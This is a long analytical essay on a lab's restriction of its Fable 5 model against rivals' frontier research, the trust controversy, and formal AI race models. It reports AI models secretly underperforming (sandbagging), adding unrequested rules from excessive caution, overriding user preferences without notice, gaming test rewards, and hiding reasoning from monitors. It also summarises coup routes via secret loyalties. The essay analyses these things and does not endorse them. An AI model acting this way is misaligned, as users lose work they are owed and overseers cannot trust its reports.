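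By November the gap seemed larger. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report based on more than two dozen sources, described unreleased models at both companies that were far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed their company could release these models safely. The sources worried that models learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing tests, and that the most advanced ones hide their reasoning from the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

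The sources were anonymous, and the article doesn't say what share of employees agrees with them, but neither company denied the problem. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face supports this, since Mills attributes it to unreleased models. Safeguards on public models also hampered the defender.

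Nobody has measured how long the public waits for models that lab staff already use. Parekh, a technology commentator, puts the wait at "a year or two" but gives no source. The wait for Anthropic's models seems to have been shorter, at least until recently. Fable 5 came out nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, although staff must have had Mythos Preview for some time before the announcement. If access speeds up research by 50 percent, as in the earlier two-lab example, a rival loses about half a month of progress for each month it waits, unless it builds something comparable in the meantime.

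Lab staff also use far more computing power than ordinary subscribers. Parekh calculates that one research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, ten times what the most generous $200-a-month plan allows in that time. This matters little between labs, because such a run would cost a rival about $1,250 at $40 per million tokens if the model were available to it.

In November OpenAI signed agreements letting four outside assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine selected unreleased models and the systems that monitor them. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, and Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms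 fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. The assessors check safety, so the agreements let the public learn more about the models without letting anybody else use them.

Halting work on a model slows a lab, but keeping the model for internal use doesn't. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and had lost ground to competitors as a result. Anthropic delayed the pretraining of new advanced models by six weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats research, internal use and public release as separate stages with their own precautions. A model that fails at the public release stage may still be useful inside the lab.

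### Research that stays unpublished

In early 2023 Google, which had published several hundred AI papers since 2019, told its researchers that they could publish only after the company had had a chance to use their findings in products. It made the change partly out of concern that its papers had helped OpenAI build ChatGPT, according to a *Washington Post* report summarised in Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever said that his own company had been wrong to share its research so openly, because AI would eventually become too powerful to give away. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety.

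Anthropic had announced a stricter principle in *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), that it generally would not publish work that makes models more capable because it did not want to speed up progress. Google later tightened its rule. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by less than six months, so the closest followers may no longer need an embargoed finding by the time they can read it.

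Labs still publish a great deal about safety, but they leave parts out. When Anthropic (2025) released a report on the risks of its models, it removed some passages because they might help people misuse AI and others because they were commercially sensitive. The progress measurements that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2026 omit the methods behind them. OpenAI's measurements show that it is speeding up but don't help others do the same, and outsiders cannot verify its loss figures.

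Chinese labs now publish more of their methods than the leading American labs do. DeepSeek's R1 paper is the best-known example. If Chinese labs stopped publishing, small Western labs would lose one of their main sources of current techniques.

### How these differ from a ban on rivals

Withholding a model from everybody costs a lab far more than refusing its rivals. The requests whose answers Anthropic first planned to weaken in Fable 5 were worth perhaps $14 million a year. If a stronger model would raise Anthropic's $81 billion of annual sales by even 5 percent, withholding it would cost about $4 billion a year. No lab would pay that merely to keep the model from a competitor. The cost is lower when the lab already sells the best public model, because customers have no better alternative, or when it lacks the chips to serve a larger one. Anthropic has sold the best public model since November.

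A rival can get around a ban more easily than it can copy an internal model. Distilling a model requires querying it, and fake accounts and resellers can't provide access to a model that isn't on sale. The rival would have to steal the model's parameters or hire people who know how the lab built it. A start-up that Anthropic refuses to serve can buy from OpenAI, but if both companies keep their best models internal, the start-up has to use whatever they choose to sell or an open-weight model.

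## The charge of distrust, and the answers to it

Anthropic secretly weakened some of Fable 5's answers for about two days in June 2026, and people were still citing the episode against the company in November. Most of these critics had probably lost little or no help with their work. They were upset because the policy seemed to reflect a low opinion of other researchers, though they disagreed about what that opinion was.

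### Anthropic's exemption for itself

Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI start-up, said it felt as if Anthropic were telling the public "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research", according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who leads the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected on safety grounds. In remarks that Goldman collected, he said that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried. He said that AI would keep advancing and one company would hold more of the power, which he called the opposite of the safe path.

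Anthropic's system card had given two safety worries, about the overall pace of AI development and about developers with weaker safeguards than its own.

If the problem is the pace of AI development, it hardly matters who does the research. A careful lab also brings dangerous systems closer, and Anthropic had the best model for its own use. Howard is right about pace, unless Anthropic slows itself down too. It has since done this a little, by delaying the pretraining of new models for six weeks.

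If the problem is weak safeguards at other labs, Anthropic can consistently exempt itself, provided its own safeguards are better. This fits the company's long-standing view that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so developers who care about safety should be at the front. The disagreement with Howard is then about whether a leader that is careful now will stay careful once nobody can catch up with it. But if safeguards are what matters, Anthropic should also be willing to help a lab whose safeguards are as good as its own, and it has offered labs no way to show that theirs are.

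Andrew Ng, who used to lead Google Brain, objected that Anthropic was refusing to help a field it had drawn on. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), he points out that his former team freely published the transformer. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding them to use its search engine to research rival ones. Both companies already have similar rules in their terms for AI. Anthropic was unusual in building the ban into the model, where honest customers could run into it by accident.

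### Outside scientists as suspects

Lambert sees his work on open models as a way to help the arrival of very powerful AI go well. He wrote in Interconnects that the limits would inevitably feel like a "declaration of superiority" by Anthropic's leaders. Behnam Neyshabur, the former Anthropic researcher who complained about the effect on medical research, also objected more generally that concentrating such abilities in a few hands slows science and does humanity more harm than good. He said he had been warning of this direction for eight months.

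Anthropic replied that it had other people in mind, mainly foreign adversaries who would ignore its terms. Mowshowitz adds that terms of service and account bans are almost useless against them. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* similarly interprets the policy as a response to worry about rivals, especially in China. On this account, Anthropic was not targeting honest researchers and tried to spare them by keeping the filter narrow. That answers the charge of distrust, but it doesn't help an honest researcher whose request the filter catches.

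Lambert accepted that the policy would affect only a small percentage of users, but he was concerned that they would include the people who study AI and spread knowledge of it outside the leading labs, whom he considers crucial to keeping it safe. Anthropic's estimate that the policy would affect 0.03 percent of traffic doesn't address this concern. An academic group sends far fewer requests than a bank, so a filter could catch most academic groups and still affect almost no traffic.

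However, a lab can have good reason to refuse every requester even if it believes most of them are honest. Suppose one requester in a hundred would misuse the help and do 200 times as much harm as an honest requester does good. Helping a hundred people would then produce 99 units of good and 200 of harm, so a lab that cannot tell them apart should refuse them all.

The answer changes if the lab can vet applicants. If vetting catches nine in ten misusers and costs a tenth of a unit per person, the expected harm falls to 20 units and the checks cost 10. Helping those who pass is then worth 99 − 20 − 10 = 69 units, so refusing everyone is a mistake. The best evidence for Lambert's complaint is that cybersecurity and biology have vetting programmes and AI research does not. Anthropic might reply that even honest AI research speeds up the field or helps its competitors, so vetting for honesty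 would not solve the problem. That reply is much weaker when the applicant is an academic who trains small models to study how they fail.

### Help that might be fake

Lambert also objected to the secrecy. He called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI". He warned that a lab could next have its model secretly manipulate a workplace whose use of AI the lab considered unsafe, but made clear that Anthropic had not done this.

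AI safety researchers study a similar behavior called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can while appearing to try. They usually worry that a model with bad goals will do this on its own initiative, whereas with Fable 5 the developer planned it. Either way, users can't tell a mediocre answer from a deliberately weakened one. They also can't report mistaken flags they never see, so Anthropic could have widened the filter over time, intentionally or not, without outsiders noticing.

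Mowshowitz agreed that the method was unacceptable but thought many critics were applying a double standard. He pointed out that every AI company, including those that release good open models, suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see. That is how models avoid sexual and violent content, and developers don't always know what else their training has suppressed.

He is right about the practice, but the effects differ. Someone who asks for a violent story can see that the violence is missing. Badly chosen settings in a training script look like any other settings, and a researcher may waste a week of computing time before noticing them. A general reluctance to write violence applies to every user, so testers can find it and publicise it, whereas Anthropic planned to weaken answers only for certain kinds of work.

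Mowshowitz also asked whether critics would demand the same complete obedience from a human executive assistant. The comparison is a good defence of refusing but not of concealment, since most employers would want an assistant who objected to a task to say so, and would sack one who secretly did it badly.

To Anthropic's credit, it published the policy. It could have weakened the answers without saying so in the system card, and few users would have worked it out. Publishing was honest, and it was also in Anthropic's interest, because a later leak would have done far more damage. But the launch announcement left the policy out, so a customer who read only that would have had a false impression.

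### Damage to other safety claims

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, feared that the policy would discredit AI safety more widely. Goldman quotes him as saying that it gave much more weight to the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Goldman also noted that safety experts who usually agree with Anthropic had joined the critics. Ng said Anthropic's claim that advances by others were unsafe "rang hollow".

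Ball was predicting what people would come to believe, and wider support for an argument doesn't make it true. The loss of credibility still matters because few outsiders can check how dangerous Claude's hacking or biology skills are, so Anthropic's limits on those skills depend partly on people believing the company. Lambert thought Anthropic was within its rights to restrict cybersecurity and biology openly, and had done so consistently, but the hidden safeguard looked to him like "market entrenchment" mixed in with reasonable policies.

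Mowshowitz replied that a firm may legitimately refuse to help competitors, even if its motives are partly commercial. He criticized Anthropic for presenting the limit as purely a safety measure and burying it in the system card. He is probably right that a franker explanation would have done the company less harm, since critics could not then have accused it of hiding a commercial motive.

By Mowshowitz's account, Ball's view soon softened. Ball thought Anthropic should have known better but had quickly corrected its mistake, and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary for now. He also saw the reaction as reviving the coalition against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take safety precautions. The governor vetoed the bill after many technology companies and open-model developers campaigned against it. If Ball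 is right, Anthropic's mistake made it harder to pass safety laws unrelated to Claude.

Finally, Mowshowitz points to how quickly Anthropic reversed course. He compares critics who consider the situation "forever ruined" to people who insist that a company get everything right the first time. If a quick apology earns a lab nothing, other labs will have less reason to make one. But trust also involves predicting what a lab will do, and researchers can reasonably base that prediction partly on what Anthropic was prepared to do before anybody objected.

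### Whether refusing a competitor means distrusting it

To trust somebody is, roughly, to expect them to use well what you give them. A chess player may trust her opponent completely and still hide her opening preparation from him because she wants to win. A lab that refuses a rival for commercial reasons is in the same position. In the earlier calculation of whether to sell or refuse, a lab has more reason to refuse a rival that is more likely to overtake it with the help. A lab can therefore refuse a rival it thinks highly of, so Brown's charge doesn't follow from the refusal alone.

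The safety reason implies distrust of at least some other developers, because Anthropic worried that they might not have safeguards to match the risks. This makes it the more insulting reason, even though it is more public-spirited. That may help explain why researchers objected much more loudly to the Fable 5 limit than to the non-compete clauses that the leading labs had used for years, though the secrecy probably explains more of it.

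A well-founded judgement that one developer is careless needn't insult the others. But Anthropic named no careless developer in its system card and set no standard that a developer could meet, so every other lab could assume that Anthropic doubted it.

Hiding the safeguard expressed a further kind of distrust. Anthropic hid it because any customer could probe a visible one. Most security relies on a similar assumption. A shop with cameras treats every visitor as a possible thief, but few visitors mind if a sign on the door tells them about the cameras.

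### What the visible fallback settled

Anthropic apologised for concealing the limit, but not for the limit itself. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the developer statement, in which the company told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why." The table compares the two versions of the Fable 5 safeguard with the limits that Anthropic later built into Fable 5.2 during training.

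| | Hidden weakening (June 9) | Visible fallback | Limits from training (Fable 5.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can users tell which answers a limit affects? | No | Yes | No |
| Does the limit depend on the request? | Yes | Yes | No, everybody gets the same model |
| Can users report a mistaken flag? | No | Yes | There are no flags |
| Does Anthropic keep the stronger ability for itself? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
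| Can trustworthy outsiders apply for an exemption? | No | No | No known route |

The visible fallback answers Lambert's complaint about secrecy and makes mistakes easier to fix. Understanding AI reported that the question "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade on June 10 and got a normal answer the next day. The biology filter made that error, but Anthropic can correct a frontier-development filter the same way once users see what it blocks.

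The fallback does not resolve Howard's and Ng's objections. Anthropic's researchers still have abilities that the company withholds from others, and Ng complained that the visible version still denied AI researchers its latest capabilities. The scope of the restriction also remains unclear, because a safety researcher can see from the flag whether it applied to her request, but not why.

Limits from training bring back a milder form of the secrecy problem, since users have no stronger version to compare the model with. Playtech's *AI-ul Claude ar strica intenționat munca utilizatorilor, dar Anthropic neagă categoric* reports that Anthropic disclosed the limits in the model's documentation and said they do not affect ordinary programming. Users can't easily check that claim, but at least Anthropic doesn't secretly single anybody out.

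### Open-weight models and usage

Ng thought Anthropic's limit and the government's June order against Fable 5 were speeding up efforts by companies and countries to secure AI that nobody else could switch off, though he gave no figures. He regarded the government's action as an even greater show of power than Anthropic's. The two actions came within days of each other, so any later move towards open-weight models could be a response to either.

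On Friday, July 24, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and 22 other companies signed a letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only major lab that had not signed, according to *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump ally who had criticised Anthropic in June, drew attention to its absence. Constantin noted that Anthropic had made the same argument for itself when the government cut off Fable 5.

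The letter shows that Anthropic was isolated, but it is weak evidence that the Fable 5 limit had turned the industry towards open models. OpenAI and Google keep their own best models closed, and they gave up little by signing.

Lambert wrote in June that Anthropic's actions had galvanised his peers who build open models. American companies released more of them later in the year. In a podcast discussion of Amazon's Ergo from around the end of November, Lambert's co-host, Florian Brand, remarked that everyone in the United States now seemed to be releasing open models, and he also mentioned pressure on China. Nvidia had released its large open model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, the week before Fable 5 came out, so it cannot have been a reaction to Anthropic's actions.

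Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open models whatever Anthropic does. Lambert (2026) explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen* that the company wants to avoid depending on a few powerful customers who would design their own chips. He calls the resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for American open models. If one executive's departure matters that much, researchers' anger at Anthropic probably had little influence on what companies released.

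Some users looked for alternatives after a refusal, but the documented cases mostly concern cybersecurity. Ng describes one in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, where Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused his team's security requests. Fable 5 flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for flaws. He compares this with Hugging Face's experience during a cyberattack. Microsoft kept Fable 5 out of its staff's version of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but The Decoder attributes this to Anthropic's requirement to store prompts and outputs for up to 30 days. Microsoft's decision is therefore not evidence of how its staff viewed the limit on AI research.

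Even a complete loss of trust among AI researchers would not show up in Anthropic's sales. The company expected the hidden safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations. If those organisations spent as much as the average customer, they brought in at most about $47 million a year at the May run rate. That run rate grew by roughly $200 million a day between May and October, so less than half a day's growth would have covered the loss if all of them had left.

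### The sabotage accusations of November

No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers how much they trusted Anthropic before and after June. The best evidence comes from a dispute in late November, when users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Pietro Schirano, a start-up founder whose LinkedIn profile lists contract work for Anthropic, claimed that Claude models obstructed AI research at every stage. He built a tool called DoNotSabotage to stop his software from giving tasks to Claude, according to Arab48's *اتهامات لـ"كلود" بعرقلة الأبحاث تضع "أنثروبيك" تحت الضغط* (2026), which drew on TechCrunch's reporting.

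Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied that the company had not trained Claude to sabotage work. He admitted it had done something like this in Fable 5's first two days, but said that some of the accusers were relying on that model's old system card.

Schirano's main evidence was that Claude admitted its mistakes when he confronted it. Drew Breunig, who founded the start-up Cmpnd, warned that this proves very little. Models tend to apologise when a user accuses them of an error, especially late in a long session, even if their original decision was right.

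Arbus blamed some of the behaviour on excessive caution, in which Claude keeps following rules it made up during a long task. He said Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own work, outside machine learning, and in Opus 5.5, which had not had Fable 5.2's training changes. If so, those changes can't be the whole cause, though outsiders have to rely on the company's account of how it trained each model.

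Another accusation was unrelated to frontier research. Jake Kozloski, the founder of the dating service Keeper, said that Claude had secretly added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin colour and had spoiled a model for estimating IQ. He published extracts from his team's conversations with Claude, which may show it acting on its own ethical judgement without telling its users. That would be a fault whoever caused it. Playtech observed that a plain refusal is easier to deal with than a change discovered hours later. Some users now suspect sabotage even in work far removed from the tasks Anthropic restricted.

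Breunig said that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working on frontier AI research, and cited its admission that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's research abilities. He is one observer, and the angriest users tend to be the loudest, but his judgement carries some weight because he rejected the evidence for sabotage in the same discussion.

Researchers could test the suspicion without access to Anthropic's training. They could give Fable 5.2 and Opus 5, which has no frontier-development classifier, the same ordinary machine-learning tasks and other programming tasks of similar difficulty. Suppose Opus 5 fails 32 percent of the machine-learning tasks and 22 percent of the others. If Fable 5.2 fails 30 and 20 percent, the gap is ten points for both models, and nothing suggests that Anthropic has weakened Fable 5.2 for machine learning in particular. If Fable 5.2 fails 40 and 20 percent,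 its gap is twice as wide, and Anthropic would have to explain why limits that supposedly spare ordinary programming affect ordinary machine learning so much.

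## Safety reasons and commercial reasons for the same restriction

The safety case for limiting Fable 5 comes from about a page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which came out four months before the model. A company can have a good safety reason for a policy that also makes it money, so the argument has to be judged on its merits before considering the motive.

### The acceleration argument

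The argument runs as follows:

1. A developer that builds powerful models helps other developers build them sooner.
2. Those developers may not have safeguards to match.
3. A developer can therefore add to the world's risk even if it keeps the risk from its own models low.
4. Refusing to help with frontier development avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break a contract.

Anthropic made the first three points in section 6.1 of the February report. It added the point about refusing in the June system card.

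Claude probably does speed up other developers, but Anthropic's February report listed other kinds of help: rivals distilling Claude, leaks of intellectual property, rivals learning how to improve their models by studying Claude, and Anthropic's own success drawing more investment and chips into AI. It did not list a rival's engineers using Claude to write training code, which the Fable 5 classifier blocks. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic expected some frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6 to a substantial degree and raised no alarm about that. The models had improved by June, so Anthropic may have come to see more danger in this use. But the revised system card supports the limit by citing section 6.1, which does not discuss it.

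Drawing in investment and chips may well be the largest of these effects, and limits on customers do not reduce it. A Lawfare article adds that competitors copy, distil and reverse-engineer AI so quickly that racing ahead often speeds them up.

Anthropic cautiously claimed that others might build similar systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The claim is strongest for developers that release open weights, because they cannot repair a model's safeguards afterwards. It is weaker for OpenAI, which says it suspended training of its most capable models to work on safety. Anthropic's own safeguards have had gaps too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 the company's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on its human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could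 access. Anthropic disclosed this itself, and the lapse doesn't show that its safeguards are worse than anybody else's. But a lab that can miss such a gap in its own systems for eleven months needs more than a general impression to judge a rival's safeguards.

Anthropic wrote that it "isn't obvious" whether faster progress makes AI more dangerous overall, and gave reasons on both sides. Faster progress leaves less time to study models that are capable enough to learn from but not yet dangerous, less time to practise safety measures, and less time for governments to adapt. But it may preserve democracies' lead over authoritarian states. It may also mean that powerful AI arrives while training methods still resemble today's, which Anthropic thinks are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous goals, and while chips are still scarce enough to slow further progress.

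These reasons don't support the same restriction for everyone. Preserving the lead of democracies is a reason to refuse Moonshot or DeepSeek, but not a start-up in San Francisco, and it might even be a reason to help the start-up. Anthropic later said that it mainly had foreign adversaries in mind. That fits its argument better than the classifier does, because the classifier screens requests regardless of who sent them.

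### Whether the lab's own speed counts

Concern about the pace of AI development also applies to Anthropic's own research, as Jeremy Howard's criticism implied, and the company partly accepts this. It called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its conclusion that its risks were low, but judged that the benefits of its work to society still outweighed the harms. The benefits it counted were mostly things only a company near the frontier can do, such as making safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy and speaking to governments with the authority of a leading developer.

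Those benefits justify keeping up with rivals but not holding them back, because Anthropic can do all of this with three rivals beside it. Its plan to develop safety practices and spread them to other companies depends on having competitors that adopt them. The reason for refusing a competitor research access is that it lacks safeguards, and a competitor that adopted these practices would have them.

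Anthropic wrote in another 2026 report that slowing the technology "would likely be a good thing" if it could be done effectively, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", but Axios noted that the company was not slowing development broadly. The later six-week delay to pretraining was a small step toward a slowdown.

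A better version of the argument is that a careful developer with a wide lead can stop to fix problems without losing its place, which it could not do with a rival close behind. On this view, the benefits of Anthropic's own speed outweigh the drawbacks, provided that it gives up some of its lead to work on safety.

### Racing to the precipice

The best-known formal model of a race to build AI is *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everybody.

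A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at *e* = 0 the teams don't care which of them wins. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 1. Each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by one point. Winning is worth *s* to it, so it gains 0.01 × *s*. But a disaster is now one point more likely in the half of cases it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.01 × ½. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = ½, so both teams settle there and the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

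With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time. Cutting corners still raises a team's chance of winning by a point, but the expected loss falls to 0.01 × ⅕. Safety drops to 20 percent and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. In general, the teams choose *s* = *µ*/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

The next table applies the paper's formulas with *e* = 1 and shows the chance of disaster, depending on what the teams know.

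| Weight of skill *µ* | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Information increases the danger because it gives some teams a reason to gamble on less safety. With two teams and *µ* = 2, teams that know nothing choose complete safety. A team that learns its own capability is only 0.5 chooses a safety level of 25 percent, since it will probably lose otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the stronger team always wins, but its safety level is limited to the size of its lead, so a lead of 0.25 again means 25 percent.

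Adding teams usually increases the danger, but not always. When each team knows only its own capability, with enmity at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the chance of disaster is about 2.1 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to come first when there are five.

A lab could cite the model as a respectable reason to refuse its rivals research access. If everyone can see who is ahead, as they roughly can from public tests, widening the lead from 0.25 to 0.5 doubles the winner's safety and cuts the chance of disaster from 75 to 50 percent. But Armstrong and colleagues also recommend lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects, which supports the opposite policy. In the two-team case with *µ* = 1 and no information, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 removes the risk entirely. A refusal that makes friendly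 competitors hostile could therefore reduce safety more than the longer lead increases it.

### What later models change

In the 2013 model, the competitor with the slightest advantage always wins the race. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* adds chance. Information about rivals can then help or harm, because competitors that learn they are far apart compete less. An early draft of that paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), found that public knowledge of capabilities is often safer than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. The lead at the AI frontier has changed every few months, so the model with chance seems more realistic.

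The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more the overall risk then depends on the losers' safety, the greater the danger, partly because weak competitors cut more corners and partly because each competitor relies on the others to take precautions. That supports Anthropic's worry about careless followers, as does *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of competing states. In the model, when rivalry is moderate or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state does not use a risky technology until it catches up. Help that lets it catch up sooner would therefore lead it to use the technology sooner.

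*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting an industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes disaster more likely. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect winning to leave them worse off. Consolidation or a cautious public competitor can sometimes improve the outcome.

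Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a similar race. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. With three labs, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With two labs, it takes 27.7 months, with a 53 percent chance, and with four, 14.6 months, with an 81 percent chance. The three-lab figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, so only the direction of the change means much.

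Gan's result on openness counts against Anthropic's policy. In Gan's model, if every lab published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications reach foreign rivals, which Gan's model omits. Selling access to an AI model is also very different from publishing the methods behind it. Still, labs can lose their reason to race when none can get ahead, as well as when one is too far ahead to catch.

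Close rivals aren't always reckless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally capable firms both pause when their capabilities are only a little beyond what safety work can handle, but race once they are far beyond it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can make firms release too early, especially when their technologies are alike, or make them hold back so that a rival finds the problems first.

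In all these models, a firm must give up speed to gain safety. Rinehart (2026) objects in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that the pressure to release new AI models has also rewarded companies for building better alignment tools. This is plausible for faults that customers notice, such as a coding agent that deletes files. It is much less plausible for a rare catastrophe, because customers cannot compare labs on something that has never happened.

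### The danger of a single winner

The 2013 model treats avoiding disaster as success and leaves out what the winner does next. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine this in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others who can refuse, such as soldiers and officials. AI that does the work of those soldiers and officials removes that check.

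"AI-Enabled Coups" (Davidson et al., 2025) describes three ways people could use AI to seize power. Leaders could replace human staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build secret loyalties into AI systems that the army or the government later relies on. Or a small group could have exclusive access to abilities such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. Restricting rivals' research access bears most directly on exclusive access. The paper recommends sharing such abilities among several independent parties so that none has them alone, but it does not recommend giving them to everybody.

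Anthropic recognises a version of this danger. In February it wrote that rapid automated research, even under human control, "could disrupt the balance of power both within and between nations". The risk applies to a lab that uses a model to speed up its own research while denying others the same help, even if the lab's safeguards against accidents were perfect.

Concentration also weakens the outside checks on a lab. METR, the UK's AI Security Institute and university groups can examine Claude partly because they can compare it with other developers' models and because some of their staff know how to build models. If only one company had frontier models, outsiders would have nothing to compare them with and fewer people with experience building models. That company would also decide which uses of the most capable AI were acceptable. In June, Anthropic put work on frontier models behind the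 same kind of barrier as hacking and biological weapons, and no outside body had a say.

A restriction that hardly slows a rival adds little to safety or to the leader's power. Anthropic's limit on OpenAI and Google is probably an example. A restriction that works increases both. For example, one might lower the chance of an AI disaster from 10 to 8 percent. If it also raised the chance of a seizure of power from 1 to 2 percent, the total risk would fall from 11 to 10 percent. If it raised that chance to 5 percent, the total would rise to 13 percent. Nobody has good estimates for any of these figures, so judging whether a restriction reduces the total risk depends heavily on how much one trusts the leader and whoever might take control of it later.

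### Why the motive is hard to read

A lab that fears careless competitors and a lab that fears losing customers would both refuse to help rivals build frontier models. If each would refuse 60 percent of the time, an outsider learns nothing from a refusal about which kind of lab made it.

Anthropic's strategy makes safety and commercial reasons even harder to separate. The company believes that staying at the frontier lets it do good, so it can regard anything that protects its revenue as helping safety too. An employee who holds that view may not be able to tell which reason motivated them. Anthropic has also said that its position is not something to preserve "at all costs", which leaves room for the two reasons to conflict.

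An outsider learns most about a lab's motives from conduct that one kind of lab would find much easier than the other. If 40 percent of safety-minded labs would limit their own research, but only 5 percent of profit-minded ones would, then seeing a lab do so multiplies the odds that it is safety-minded by eight. Seeing it decline lowers those odds by only about a third, because most safety-minded labs would decline too. Declining therefore does not prove a commercial motive. The test also applies only to worries about pace, since a lab worried about weak safeguards elsewhere can consistently exempt itself.

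The two motives lead to the most different decisions about rivals with good safeguards. A lab with commercial motives most wants to refuse a strong competitor that could overtake it, however careful that competitor is, while a lab worried about safeguards most wants to refuse a careless one, even if it is small and years behind. If Anthropic let any lab that passed an independent audit use Fable 5 for frontier development, that would be good evidence that the restriction is for safety. The lack of such an offer is weaker evidence against the safety reason, since audits take work and a lab may also worry about the pace of AI development.

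A rule should also fit the harm that is supposed to justify it. Anthropic's business terms bar customers from building any competing product, even though a rival chat app built on Claude adds nothing to the dangers in section 6.1. But a poor fit can have innocent causes, as when imprecise classifiers catch harmless requests.

Disclosure is better evidence of a lab's accountability than of its motive, since a lab acting for either safety or commercial reasons could want a filter that people can't probe. A company's wording can still hint at its motive. In the system card's section on new safeguards, Anthropic explained the limit as a response to risk, but in the chapter on model welfare it called the same measures "competitive use safeguards". That phrase may only refer to the clause in Anthropic's terms, so a single heading is weak evidence.

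A restriction is stronger evidence of a safety motive when it costs the lab money it won't get back. By that measure, Anthropic's 2025 ban on companies under Chinese ownership is much better evidence than the Fable 5 limit, which put little revenue at risk. A precaution that costs little can still be a good one, but if it also protects the lab's lead, a lab with purely commercial motives would choose it too.

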